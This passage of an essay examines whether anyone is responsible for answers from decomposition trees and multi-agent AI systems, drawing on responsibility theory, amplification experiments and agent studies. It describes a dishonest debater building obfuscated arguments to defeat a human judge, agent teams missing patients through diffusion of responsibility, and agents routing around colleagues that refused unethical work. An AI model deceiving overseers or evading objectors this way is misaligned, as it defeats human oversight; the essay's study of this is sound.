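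The bridge tree can illustrate what he meant by pressure. Suppose the overseer collects a thousand draft recommendations and forwards whichever one the council finds most convincing. This procedure selects for persuasiveness, even if every draft came from an honest worker. A tree that asks two factual questions and applies the both-yes rule doesn't. It might still give a bad answer, because worker A could misread the report, but no step in it favors answers that mislead the council.

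One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness, since ordinary employees already have aims that differ from their employers'. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure but did not claim to have done so. He said it could arise if people in the tree ran powerful searches of their own to stay competitive, if ideas that spread easily from person to person crowded out better ones, or if a worker sometimes started pursuing a harmful aim, either at random or because of an unusual situation.

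The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Christiano accepted that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". He also accepted that amplification works no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the original, and that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things". He ended by recommending that people give Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Here they disagreed mainly about whether the hardest kind of thinking can be split into pieces that short-lived workers can both handle and understand.

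Christiano proposed finding simple, concrete tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed, then running experiments to see who was right. The optimisation example itself was unsuitable because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split tasks like the optimisation example fairly, without becoming "human transistors", and expected good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, the commenter agreed that they hadn't appeared. Work on some easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than hoped. A tree of today's AI models would not settle the original challenge either, since every node would already know calculus.

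Christiano proposes a way for an answer to be harmless even when no single person understands how the tree reached it. If his proposal succeeded completely, that would be a good reason to use the answer, but it wouldn't make the answer anyone's decision.

### How long a worker has to think

In another discussion under Yudkowsky's post, two commenters tried to find the point at which workers stop reasoning and become transistors. One asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year. The other thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. That is about 190 years of thought against seven days, so the doubter was clearly not worried about the total amount of effort. A scientist can absorb earlier discoveries and add something in a week, but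 ten minutes is too short even for the reading.

The reply was that nobody has to absorb all of it. One person could handle constraint A, another constraint B, and a third could refer to "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing the details of either. Pointers in strong HCH work much like this. The answer is ingenious, but it describes a theory that no participant has in mind.

The commenter who gave this answer admitted that it raises the problem of how people who only manipulate a theory formally could tell that it does nothing worse than make predictions. The commenter hoped that a theory capable of sabotage would have to contain thoughts about sabotage, and that other workers could examine those thoughts piece by piece. This assumes that hard thinking can be split up, which Yudkowsky doubted.

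The view that nobody decides the answer seems to depend a good deal on how much time the designer gives each node. With a week per node, the person at the top might come to understand the main reasons for an answer and adopt it as their own, but if they have only ten minutes and the question is hard enough, they might never be able to.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a version of this problem in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual solutions, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to assess each official's personal responsibility, using criteria of cause and will.

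According to a review of his later book, *Restoring Responsibility*, he assigns major responsibility to the people who design institutions. Even junior officials bear some responsibility, which he measures by what an average official could have accomplished in the same circumstances. By that standard, worker A is responsible for little beyond reading the inspection report carefully, because an average worker with one question and no context could not have done much else.

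When many hands produce an outcome, the people responsible are hard to identify. A responsibility void is more radical because no individual is responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) holds that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they made a suitably autonomous choice, their conduct was one of the outcome's causes, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A void occurs when people produce an outcome together and none of them meets all three conditions.

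Under their generous test, a person's act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome. Suppose three workers all reply that a bridge is unsafe, and the majority decides. No single reply was needed, because the other two would have been enough, but each reply is a necessary part of some pair, so all three count as causes. Members of a unanimous group therefore can't escape blame by saying that the others' replies would have been enough.

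Voids can arise because of the condition about doing otherwise. In an example from *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018), two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both chose freely, and both choices helped cause the failure. But neither had an option with a smaller chance of failure, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

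### When nobody could have known

Pettit thought that votes on separate premises could also create a responsibility void. The three employees in his example each oppose the pay sacrifice that their votes produce, so he concluded that none of them was to blame for it. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, report Braham and van Hees's 2011 reply to such cases, which is that each voter could have made the outcome less likely by voting no on every premise, even those they believed. If insincere voting is acceptable, all of them are responsible.

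Duijf and Van De Putte also study procedures in which a group votes on several findings and a fixed rule derives the decision. They prove that some of these procedures allow voids even when insincere voting is acceptable. Roughly speaking, voids are impossible if a yes on a given finding always counts in the same direction. The both-yes rule meets this condition, since finding the bridge unsafe can only count towards closing it. So if three workers voted on each question, the theorem would seem to guarantee that at least one of them was responsible for the result.

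But that conclusion depends on what the workers know. Braham and van Hees assume that people know which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not what the others will do. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that someone who could not have known where an action would lead should be assessed differently. The bridge workers don't know what their replies are for, so they could not have voted insincerely to save the bridge.

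In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) hold a person responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, the person could have guaranteed the opposite outcome and knew how to. They illustrate the need for knowledge with an example in which Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks. His choice settles the outcome, but it would be unfair to blame him because he can't see which straw is which.

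Worker A fails this test in the same way as Bob. A "no" would have kept the bridge open, but worker A didn't know about the both-yes rule. For all worker A knew, only an unsafe bridge would qualify for a repair grant that kept it open. Worker B is in a similar position. By this test, the closure therefore can't be attributed to either worker, although either could have prevented it.

Full information would not remove every responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao describe a missile site where two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. Either officer can stop a launch, but neither can guarantee one. If the president orders a launch and it doesn't happen, nobody counts as responsible, not even an officer who refused to turn a key. That sounds wrong, and Naumov and Tao mention that other writers use a second notion of responsibility, for seeing to it that something happens. Under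 the both-yes rule, the two bridge workers are in the same position as the officers, so a decision to keep the bridge open would leave a gap even if both workers knew everything.

By their main theorem, when everybody has full information and only two outcomes are possible, an arrangement has no gaps exactly when every path to a result includes someone who could, at some point, have dictated either outcome. For example, suppose a dean can decide a matter alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes. No committee member is ever individually responsible, because none can guarantee an outcome. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate in this way to avoid making unpopular decisions, but by their definition the dean is responsible even after delegating.

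If the town has a mayor who could have closed the bridge or kept it open without consulting anybody, the mayor is in the dean's position, and putting the question to a tree does not change that. If the power instead belongs to a council that votes by majority, no councillor could have dictated the result, and the gap returns. The theorem also fails when there is a third possible outcome. If the answer can be "yes", "no" or "maybe", someone may be able to prevent any particular result without being able to guarantee one, and that is enough to close the gap without a dictator.

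Avoiding voids also has a drawback. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures without a dictator, the only way to rule out voids is to let different people be responsible for different features of an outcome. They imagine a hiring committee with a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben, who works on social choice theory. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, shares responsibility for hiring someone in that field, but not for hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, shares responsibility for hiring a man, but not for hiring a social choice theorist. Responsibility for a tree's answer may be divided in the same way. Worker A would be responsible for the finding that the bridge is unsafe, and whoever wrote the both-yes rule would be responsible for the weight it gives to ambulances.

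### Understanding, control and responsibility

"Nobody decides the answer" can mean that nobody understands it, that nobody controls it, or that nobody is responsible for it. The examples show that one of these can be true while another is false.

| Case | Who understands the whole? | Who could have changed the result? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translation in the stadium | Zarubin | Zarubin on purpose, any delegate by accident | Zarubin |
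| The friends who fail to meet | Both friends | Either friend, but only by luck | Nobody |
| The closure of the bridge | The overseer, in outline | Either worker without knowing it, or whoever wrote the rule | The mayor, if the mayor could have decided alone |
| A tree of arithmetic-only workers that invents an advanced method | Possibly nobody | Any worker by accident, or the designer in general ways | Perhaps whoever chose to rely on it |

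The stadium example is a good reason to think that people can produce a correct answer without understanding what they are doing. Yudkowsky argues that such people also can't direct the answer by their own values. This is weaker than the claim that nobody controls the answer, since a worker can still spoil it, the designer can change the rules, and whoever receives it can ignore it. His argument also applies only where the understanding is missing, so it has little force against the bridge tree, where the overseer could read the inspection report in an afternoon.

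To conclude that nobody is responsible for the answer because nobody understands it, one must also assume that ignorance excuses everyone involved. It probably excuses worker A, who had no reason to suspect a closure. It is a much weaker excuse for an official who acts on an answer knowing that nobody can explain it. That official may not be responsible for the mistake inside the tree, but is responsible for relying on an answer that nobody had checked as a whole.

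Pettit worried that if nobody could ever be blamed for what a group does, its members would organise themselves to avoid blame. His remedy was to hold the group itself responsible, which is hard to do with a tree whose workers never met and left after answering one question each. A council that wanted to close the bridge without taking the blame could choose such a tree for that reason, but choosing it would be a decision that somebody understood, controlled and could answer for.

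## When trained models take the place of the people in the tree

The workers at the old bridge and the mathematicians in the stadium were people. Under the safety proposals, models would do most of this work, because nobody could hire thousands of people for every question. If a model answers every subquestion, or answers the council directly, one could argue that the decision is the model's, because its computation produced the words "close it" and no person may have thought about this bridge. One objection is that developers trained the model to answer as some person would.

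### The training loop

Iterated amplification alternates between letting a person H consult copies of a model X and training X to match H's answers. Christiano and colleagues run this loop as four processes at the same time:

1. H answers sample questions by putting subquestions to X, and the system records everything H asks and concludes.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
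3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly.

X starts by answering at random, so at first it can learn only what H can answer without help. It then builds on those answers round by round, as Hannah's models did.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time, but it also means that X learns from one model directing copies of another. Christiano and colleagues expected X to take over more of H's role as it improved, including choosing subquestions and eventually some of the weighing of considerations. By then, the person would contribute to a new answer mostly through what they had done in the past.

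### One question in a hundred

Christiano's early proposal was a simpler way to reduce the person's work. A machine consults Hugh on about 1% of questions and learns from a log of his answers to predict how he would answer the rest.

The predictor's usefulness depends on which questions Hugh practises on. Christiano noticed that a predictor could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and still be useless, because nearly all random strings are gibberish and it might be wrong about every question that made sense. He also wondered how a person would react if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method. He proposed drawing the practice questions from the predictor's own forecast of what the machine's users, including Hugh, would ask it.

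Hugh's workload stays small only if he asks few questions, since each one may lead to another request for his help. If he asks 50 questions every time, a question from outside leads to 0.02 consultations on average. If he asks 100 or more, the expected number is infinite, so the 1% rate would have to come down.

If the predictions are perfect, the machine's answers satisfy J = R[J] and count as Hugh's considered judgment by definition. But a correct prediction of what Hugh would have decided may still not be his decision. A good pollster may know how someone will vote, but the forecast doesn't count as a vote. The distinction is less clear if Hugh approves every repair under £100 and his assistant orders one without asking. Most people would probably call that Hugh's decision, or at least his policy, because he set up the arrangement, knows what it covers and can end it. With the predicting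 machine, he knows only that it will predict him. He needs it because he can't foresee its answers to hard questions.

The 1% of consultations that Hugh answers himself can show that the machine's predictions are reliable. If his answers matched its predictions in all of 300 randomly chosen consultations, its error rate would very likely be below about 1%. But Hugh would not have approved the predictions he didn't check, just as a tax inspector who checks one return in a hundred has not approved the other 99.

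A better argument for calling the decision the model's concerns mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that Hugh would close the bridge, Hugh neither made that decision nor would have made it, so it seems to be the model's. But the model goes through the same sort of process when its prediction is right, so it would be odd to attribute only the wrong answers to it.

### Copying an answer or seeking approval

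Everything so far assumes that the model copies a person, as in $\mathrm{HCH}^P$, the version of HCH built from a predictor P. Christiano also described $\text{max-HCH}^A$, which instead uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A that learns by trial and error to get high scores. The algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting $\text{max-HCH}^A$.

A model trained to imitate Hugh will recommend closing the bridge if he would. A model trained to produce answers he approves of might instead propose moving the ambulance station to the other bank, which Hugh would never have thought of but rates highly when he reads it. The idea came from the model and Hugh contributed the standard it met, so his claim to have originated the decision is much weaker than with the imitator, even if he likes the answer better than his own.

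Christiano's intuition was that the approval-seeking version could probably be as capable as its underlying algorithm, while the imitating version probably could not. This gives developers a reason to prefer the approval-seeking version, whose answers come less from the person. Christiano and colleagues used only imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified person and training X to maximise it.

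The quality of the approval also affects how good the actions are. Christiano thought that choosing actions to maximise the score ideal HCH would give them was much more likely to produce good actions than $\text{max-HCH}^A$. But nobody can run ideal HCH, so a real person has to score the actions, with advice from copies of the system they are rating.

The two versions may also be hard to separate in practice. If Hugh would approach a hard problem by collecting a thousand drafts and picking his favourite, a faithful imitation of Hugh would do the same.

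### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small problems with exact answers.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the connected group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
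| Shortest path | The number of steps between two points along one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all entries that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The shuffling task shows how each round of the loop builds on the one before. The expert can look up where one shuffle sends an item. To find where the item goes after twelve shuffles, the expert asks X where it is after six, then asks where an item starting from there would be after six more. In symbols, $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$, with one extra shuffle at the end for odd numbers. The expert can work out two or three shuffles without X. Once X has learned those, the expert can use it to work out four to seven. Once X has learned those too, the expert can work out eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

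X learned all five tasks. It learned at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed about twice as much computation per question. X needed only the thousands of expert queries in the table, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The "expert" was an algorithm that the researchers had written for each task, not a person, and they said that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real questions. The setup resembles Alice's lookup table, since programmers had fixed every split in advance. But X did not simply run their rules, which would have been an inefficient way to solve any of the five tasks directly. It presumably learned shortcuts.

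The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a complicated skill from simple decompositions, but almost no evidence about whose decision an answer is. Every question had one right answer, so nobody's values could affect it, and X would give that answer whether it had learned the expert's approach or found a different one that worked.

### Models that split the questions themselves

In 2018 the researchers used the tree for training and then discarded it. Many systems in 2025 and 2026 build a new tree for each request, and a model decides how to build it.

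*Recursive Language Models* describes a system in which a model uses code to divide a long input among other model calls. The model at the top starts with little more than the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reading the rest, so it may never read the whole input. On a test that involves comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it scored 58, and with up to three levels it scored 76.

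The same paper trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, using 1,000 selected records of a much larger model doing it. So the small model learned from another model how to split tasks, and any person's way of splitting them reached it only indirectly.

These trees are often shallow. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that a second level made results worse. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. GPT-5's results had mostly improved a little with a second level, so the best depth seems to depend on the model and the task.

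Other systems are wide. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "Agent Swarm" that splits a task and works on the parts simultaneously. According to Moonshot, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 steps without predefined roles or hand-written workflows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a later version raised these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

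*SwarmBench* (2026) defines such a swarm in general terms. One model, the orchestrator, plans the task, creates and coordinates the sub-agents, and writes the final result. It also chooses each sub-agent's role, underlying model, tools and instructions while the task is running. In the bridge tree, the designer made these choices. An orchestrator therefore has a stronger claim than any one person in the bridge story had, because it both designs and oversees its particular tree.

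People still design the orchestrator. Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into deciding when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give a task to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Moonshot says it trained its orchestrator to coordinate sub-agents. The public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code has no information on whether training targeted coordination. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

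Developers accept the extra complexity of multi-agent systems because they can work much better. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of such systems, changed his mind after reading Anthropic's account of its research tool. In Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, although such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary chat.

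### How much of the work people see

A person who uses one of these systems always sees the request and usually sees the result, but how much they see in between is less clear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million individual actions, such as running a piece of code, by AI agents that the company's customers had built. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where the work is hardest to follow.

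These numbers are rough because Claude made the classifications, many of the agents were probably not trees, and Anthropic could not see checks that customers did elsewhere. "Involved in some way" also doesn't mean that anybody read the step, so the share of steps that people read could be much lower.

Anthropic has more data on how people use Claude Code, its programming tool. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when needed instead of approving each step, which gives them some control over the outcome but leaves most steps to the model.

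Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring whose decisions these are. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A message from a user set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

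This division of labour, with people choosing ends and the model choosing means, may be less reassuring than it sounds. In the bridge example, deciding what counts as "unsafe" would look like a detail of execution, but it could settle whether the bridge closes. A percentage of decisions doesn't show which ones mattered. The study also left out sessions that run without a person taking part. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they probably include many of the trees that people see least.

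### One model, alone and in a team

In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a program written by a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught far fewer cases than one written by a single agent. If the decision belonged to the model, it should presumably have been roughly the same however the developers arranged the work.

Each coder in a team worked on one module and could not message the others. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. A coder responsible for one module may never run the whole program and so never discover that it misses patients. Or the coder may discover this but treat it as someone else's problem.

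To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the difference between arrangements disappeared after accounting for these three behaviours. The table pools five Claude models and shows gains over the plain team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught.

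| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team | Gain left after accounting for the behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

One coder, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager's document of safety requirements seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module, which would explain why it works well alongside a lead. The document did not lead to more testing. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant.

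The link to diffusion of responsibility is plausible but not certain. The model that read the records knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its notes, although it had to support each note with a quotation. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles. The instructions were to allow at most 5% misinformation in the top 50 articles and reach at least five million views, which was impossible with the articles available. Teams scored 12 to 17 points lower on safety than single agents with four of the models, and 3 points lower with Mythos Preview. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. A lead and a document together closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, where 8 points remained. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies'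 models may behave differently.

Mythos Preview did much better working alone, so it is hard to say that "Mythos Preview decided" to miss those patients. The coders mostly did what the manager asked, which is usually what developers want. The same could happen in a tree of Hughs, because a conscientious person given one module may also assume that somebody else is checking the rest. Anyone who says the model made the decision therefore needs to specify whether they mean the orchestrator, a sub-agent or the trained model that all the agents share.

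The safety lead makes it easier to say who decided. Srinivasan and colleagues think this depends on knowing the whole system's goal and having the authority to pursue it, and worker A at the bridge had neither. A node with both could reasonably count as the one that decided, at least on safety.

Without that authority, even an outright refusal may have little effect. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up a consultancy in which agents wrote business proposals by emailing one another. When some agents refused to take part in an ethically doubtful project, the others stopped writing to them and carried on. An agent working alone can stop a project by refusing, but an agent in the consultancy could only withdraw its own contribution. With Claude Opus 4.1, refusals explained about 22% of the difference in ethics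 scores between single agents and organisations. The proposals that single agents did write were also less harmful than those from organisations.

### Whether a person's influence survives training

Someone who thinks the answer is still Hugh's can reply that training carries his judgment into the model, which then applies it for him, much as a letter can deliver his opinion when he isn't in the room. This is true only if different judgments from Hugh would lead to different answers. If he had given more weight to ambulances when he answered practice questions, the model should be more willing to keep the bridge open.

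This first requires that the training signal contain his judgments. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues it would, because the model's goal comes only from how H splits questions and combines the answers. Orchestrators may learn from quite different signals. Zhang lists rewards for the speed gained by working in parallel, for splitting a task correctly and for combining results well. People still have influence because they choose these rewards, but it is the general influence of a designer and need not include anyone's view about bridges.

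Hugh's influence also has to extend to questions he never answered. Christiano and colleagues note that the practice questions must cover all the subquestions that come up, and leave this to the system's designer. If Hugh never had to weigh safety against access, the model has to extrapolate, and its answer may depend as much on its other training as on him.

Hugh's influence then has to last through many rounds. If each round lost 1% of what he cares about and nothing restored it, about 60% would be left after fifty rounds. He takes part in every round, so he could correct some of the losses, but in later rounds he would depend on the model for most of what he knew about a question. His influence also has to survive when copies of the model work together, and the sepsis results give reason to doubt that it would.

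Researchers could test much of this directly by training one model with an overseer who insists on a route for ambulances and another with an overseer who doesn't, then comparing the models' answers about new bridges, both alone and in teams. The 2018 experiment could not make this comparison because its expert was an algorithm with no opinions.

Even a model that passed would not clearly make the decision Hugh's. An engineering professor may have taught every engineer in the county how to balance safety against access, and different teaching might have changed all their recommendations, but nobody would say that the professor closed the old bridge. Hugh has a better claim, because the developers trained the model specifically to answer as he would. But he may have answered his last practice question years ago and never have heard of this town. If the shopkeeper asked him why the bridge had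 closed, he could explain why he cares about ambulances, but he would have to read the inspection report before saying anything about the bridge.

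## Whether approval of every step amounts to approval of the answer

Hugh can't explain the closure of a bridge he has never heard of, but he might still defend it by pointing out that someone who reasons as he does approved every step leading to it. Most claims to own an assembled answer rely on some version of this defence. If approving each small step doesn't amount to approving the whole, the answer from a tree of Hughs doesn't represent Hugh's judgment, and a group or a designer also has less reason to stand by the result. Yudkowsky's argument that well-meaning parts can form a harmful system is one reason to doubt that approving the steps amounts to approving the whole.

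Much of this dispute is factual. Researchers have tested how good answers are when people or models work on one piece at a time, and have proved some theorems about when local checks are enough. A local check is a judgment on one step by someone who cannot see the rest of the tree.

### A hundred small approvals

Suppose a tree accepts an argument only if every step passes, the rule Ought used in its film-review experiment. Suppose also that the argument is sound, each step has its own judge, and each judge passes a sound step with probability 0.95. If the judges' mistakes are independent, an argument with n steps passes with probability $0.95^n$. The table shows the result for these judges and for two sets of more reliable judges.

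| Steps in a sound argument | Judges pass 95% of sound steps | Judges pass 99% | Judges pass 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

If every step in a tree of 100 must be approved, fairly good judges will reject nearly every sound argument. For 95% of sound arguments to be accepted, each judge would have to approve 99.95% of sound steps, and judges that lenient might also approve more flawed steps.

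A false argument with one flawed step passes only if the judge of that step misses the flaw and all the other judges pass their sound steps. If judges miss a flaw 30% of the time and pass a sound step 95% of the time, a false argument with four steps passes about 26% of the time, and one with 100 steps about 0.2% of the time. Most rejections of the long argument come from judges who object to sound steps, so its lower pass rate doesn't show stricter scrutiny. At either length, a sound argument is about 3.2 times as likely to pass as one with a single flaw (0.95 divided by 0.3). Approval of all 100 steps is therefore no better at ruling out a single flaw than one judge's approval of the step that might contain it.

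Judges are independent if one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. Real judges often share training, instructions and blind spots, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. If all 100 judges are too strict on the same days, a sound argument still passes on most other days, so its chances are much better than 0.6%. Shared blind spots do more harm when a designer gives the same step to several judges as a precaution. Three independent judges who each miss a flaw 30% of the time will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, such as a misleading phrase, they could all miss it close to 30% of the time. Copies of one person or one model are especially likely to miss a flaw for the same reason.

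A sensible person can approve every step and still reject the answer. If Hugh is 95% sure of each of 100 independent claims, he should be more than 99% sure that at least one is false. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in his book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. So asking each copy of Hugh about its own step is different from asking Hugh about the conclusion.

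The calculation also depends on the assumptions that a wrong answer must contain a wrong step and that the judge of that step can tell it is wrong. Two early experiments with people suggest that neither assumption is safe.

### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, researchers studying factored cognition asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each volunteer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler, which automatically checks final answers. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

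The researchers estimated that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams averaged 72 minutes per problem, so they had a reasonable amount of time and used it badly. But they spread that time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The researchers also did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners work inefficiently in relay, but only weak evidence about what a well-organised tree could do.

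The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle about the digits of numbers. One line of their code wrongly marked a number's first digit as "False", and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Nobody had formally approved that line, but each player who built on it treated it as correct. Most had little choice, because each had only ten minutes to read the puzzle, the notes and the code.

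These players could see the whole problem and everyone's notes, so they had more information than a node in a decomposition tree, but they lacked the time to use it. One participant recalled that some documents ran to ten pages and took the full ten minutes to read, while the best turns began with a clear next step. For example, one puzzle needed a quick test for prime numbers, which a player could write without understanding the puzzle. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code. Local checking can therefore fail even when local work goes well, because a person may need much more context to find a mistake than to write the next piece.

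### A dance that became a marriage

The second experiment split its task into a tree and deliberately limited what the judges could see. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book.

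Paid labelers trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two it had written. They judged a summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so an accurate summary of an inaccurate summary counted as good. Wu and colleagues recognised this problem and would have liked labelers to consult the original text when something seemed confusing, but this would have complicated the work, and the model could not have processed enough of the book.

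Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the model's summaries of them. The whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries for any single subtask. The best model earned six points out of seven for just over 5% of its summaries, and on average it did much worse than people. The researchers attributed the drop to errors that accumulated from level to level. The raters had also read the book, so they could see mistakes that checks on individual subtasks could not reveal.

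Some of the differences between summaries didn't come from anyone's judgment. The program cut the text at partly random points, and moving the cuts changed the summaries considerably, even when the model was set to always produce its most likely output.

In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A labeler who saw only the same passage might well have approved that summary. Every summary higher in the tree could then repeat the error while being faithful to its input.

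Wu and colleagues also describe a failure that can happen without a mistake at any step. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor to belong in a chapter summary. If each chapter summary correctly omits these details, the summary of the book will miss one of its main themes, and no judge, however good, could catch this by checking each step on its own.

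Current models can take in an entire novel at once, so the limit that caused the confusion over the dance in Jane Austen's novel no longer applies to most books. Developers still split inputs that are longer or harder to compare, as in the recursive language models described earlier. The context missing from a part is now more likely to be in a large archive or code base than in the same chapter.

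### Flaws that nobody can locate

If checking every step takes too much work, it might be enough to find the one step worth checking. AI safety via debate proposed doing this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each debater breaks its case into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to attack, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. An honest debater should lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument, so checking one step would be almost as good as checking them all.

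In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported a way for the dishonest side to win. The dishonest debater builds an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater wants to argue that it is prime, and picks some number X in the range where a factor could lie. The argument has two steps:

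1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

One of the steps must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the dishonest one splits its range again and makes the same two claims about the halves. By the time the range is small enough to check, it almost certainly contains no factor. The judge finds that the dishonest debater was right about that range and has no reason to doubt the rest.

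Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a judge who examines a thousand of them has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to reject this particular trick. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been using. To build one, a debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports their answer. If the claims are independent, a debater with a wrong answer who makes ten of them has about a 99.9% chance of having made at least one false claim, without knowing which claims are false.

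Honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the physics questions, the trees reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

Approval of every step can still amount to approval of the answer, since a judge who correctly checked all million steps would reach the false one and reject it. But checking them all is impractical, and sampling or debate doesn't replace it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They expected the same limit to affect iterated amplification, and believed that many important decisions have no supporting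 argument of either kind.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

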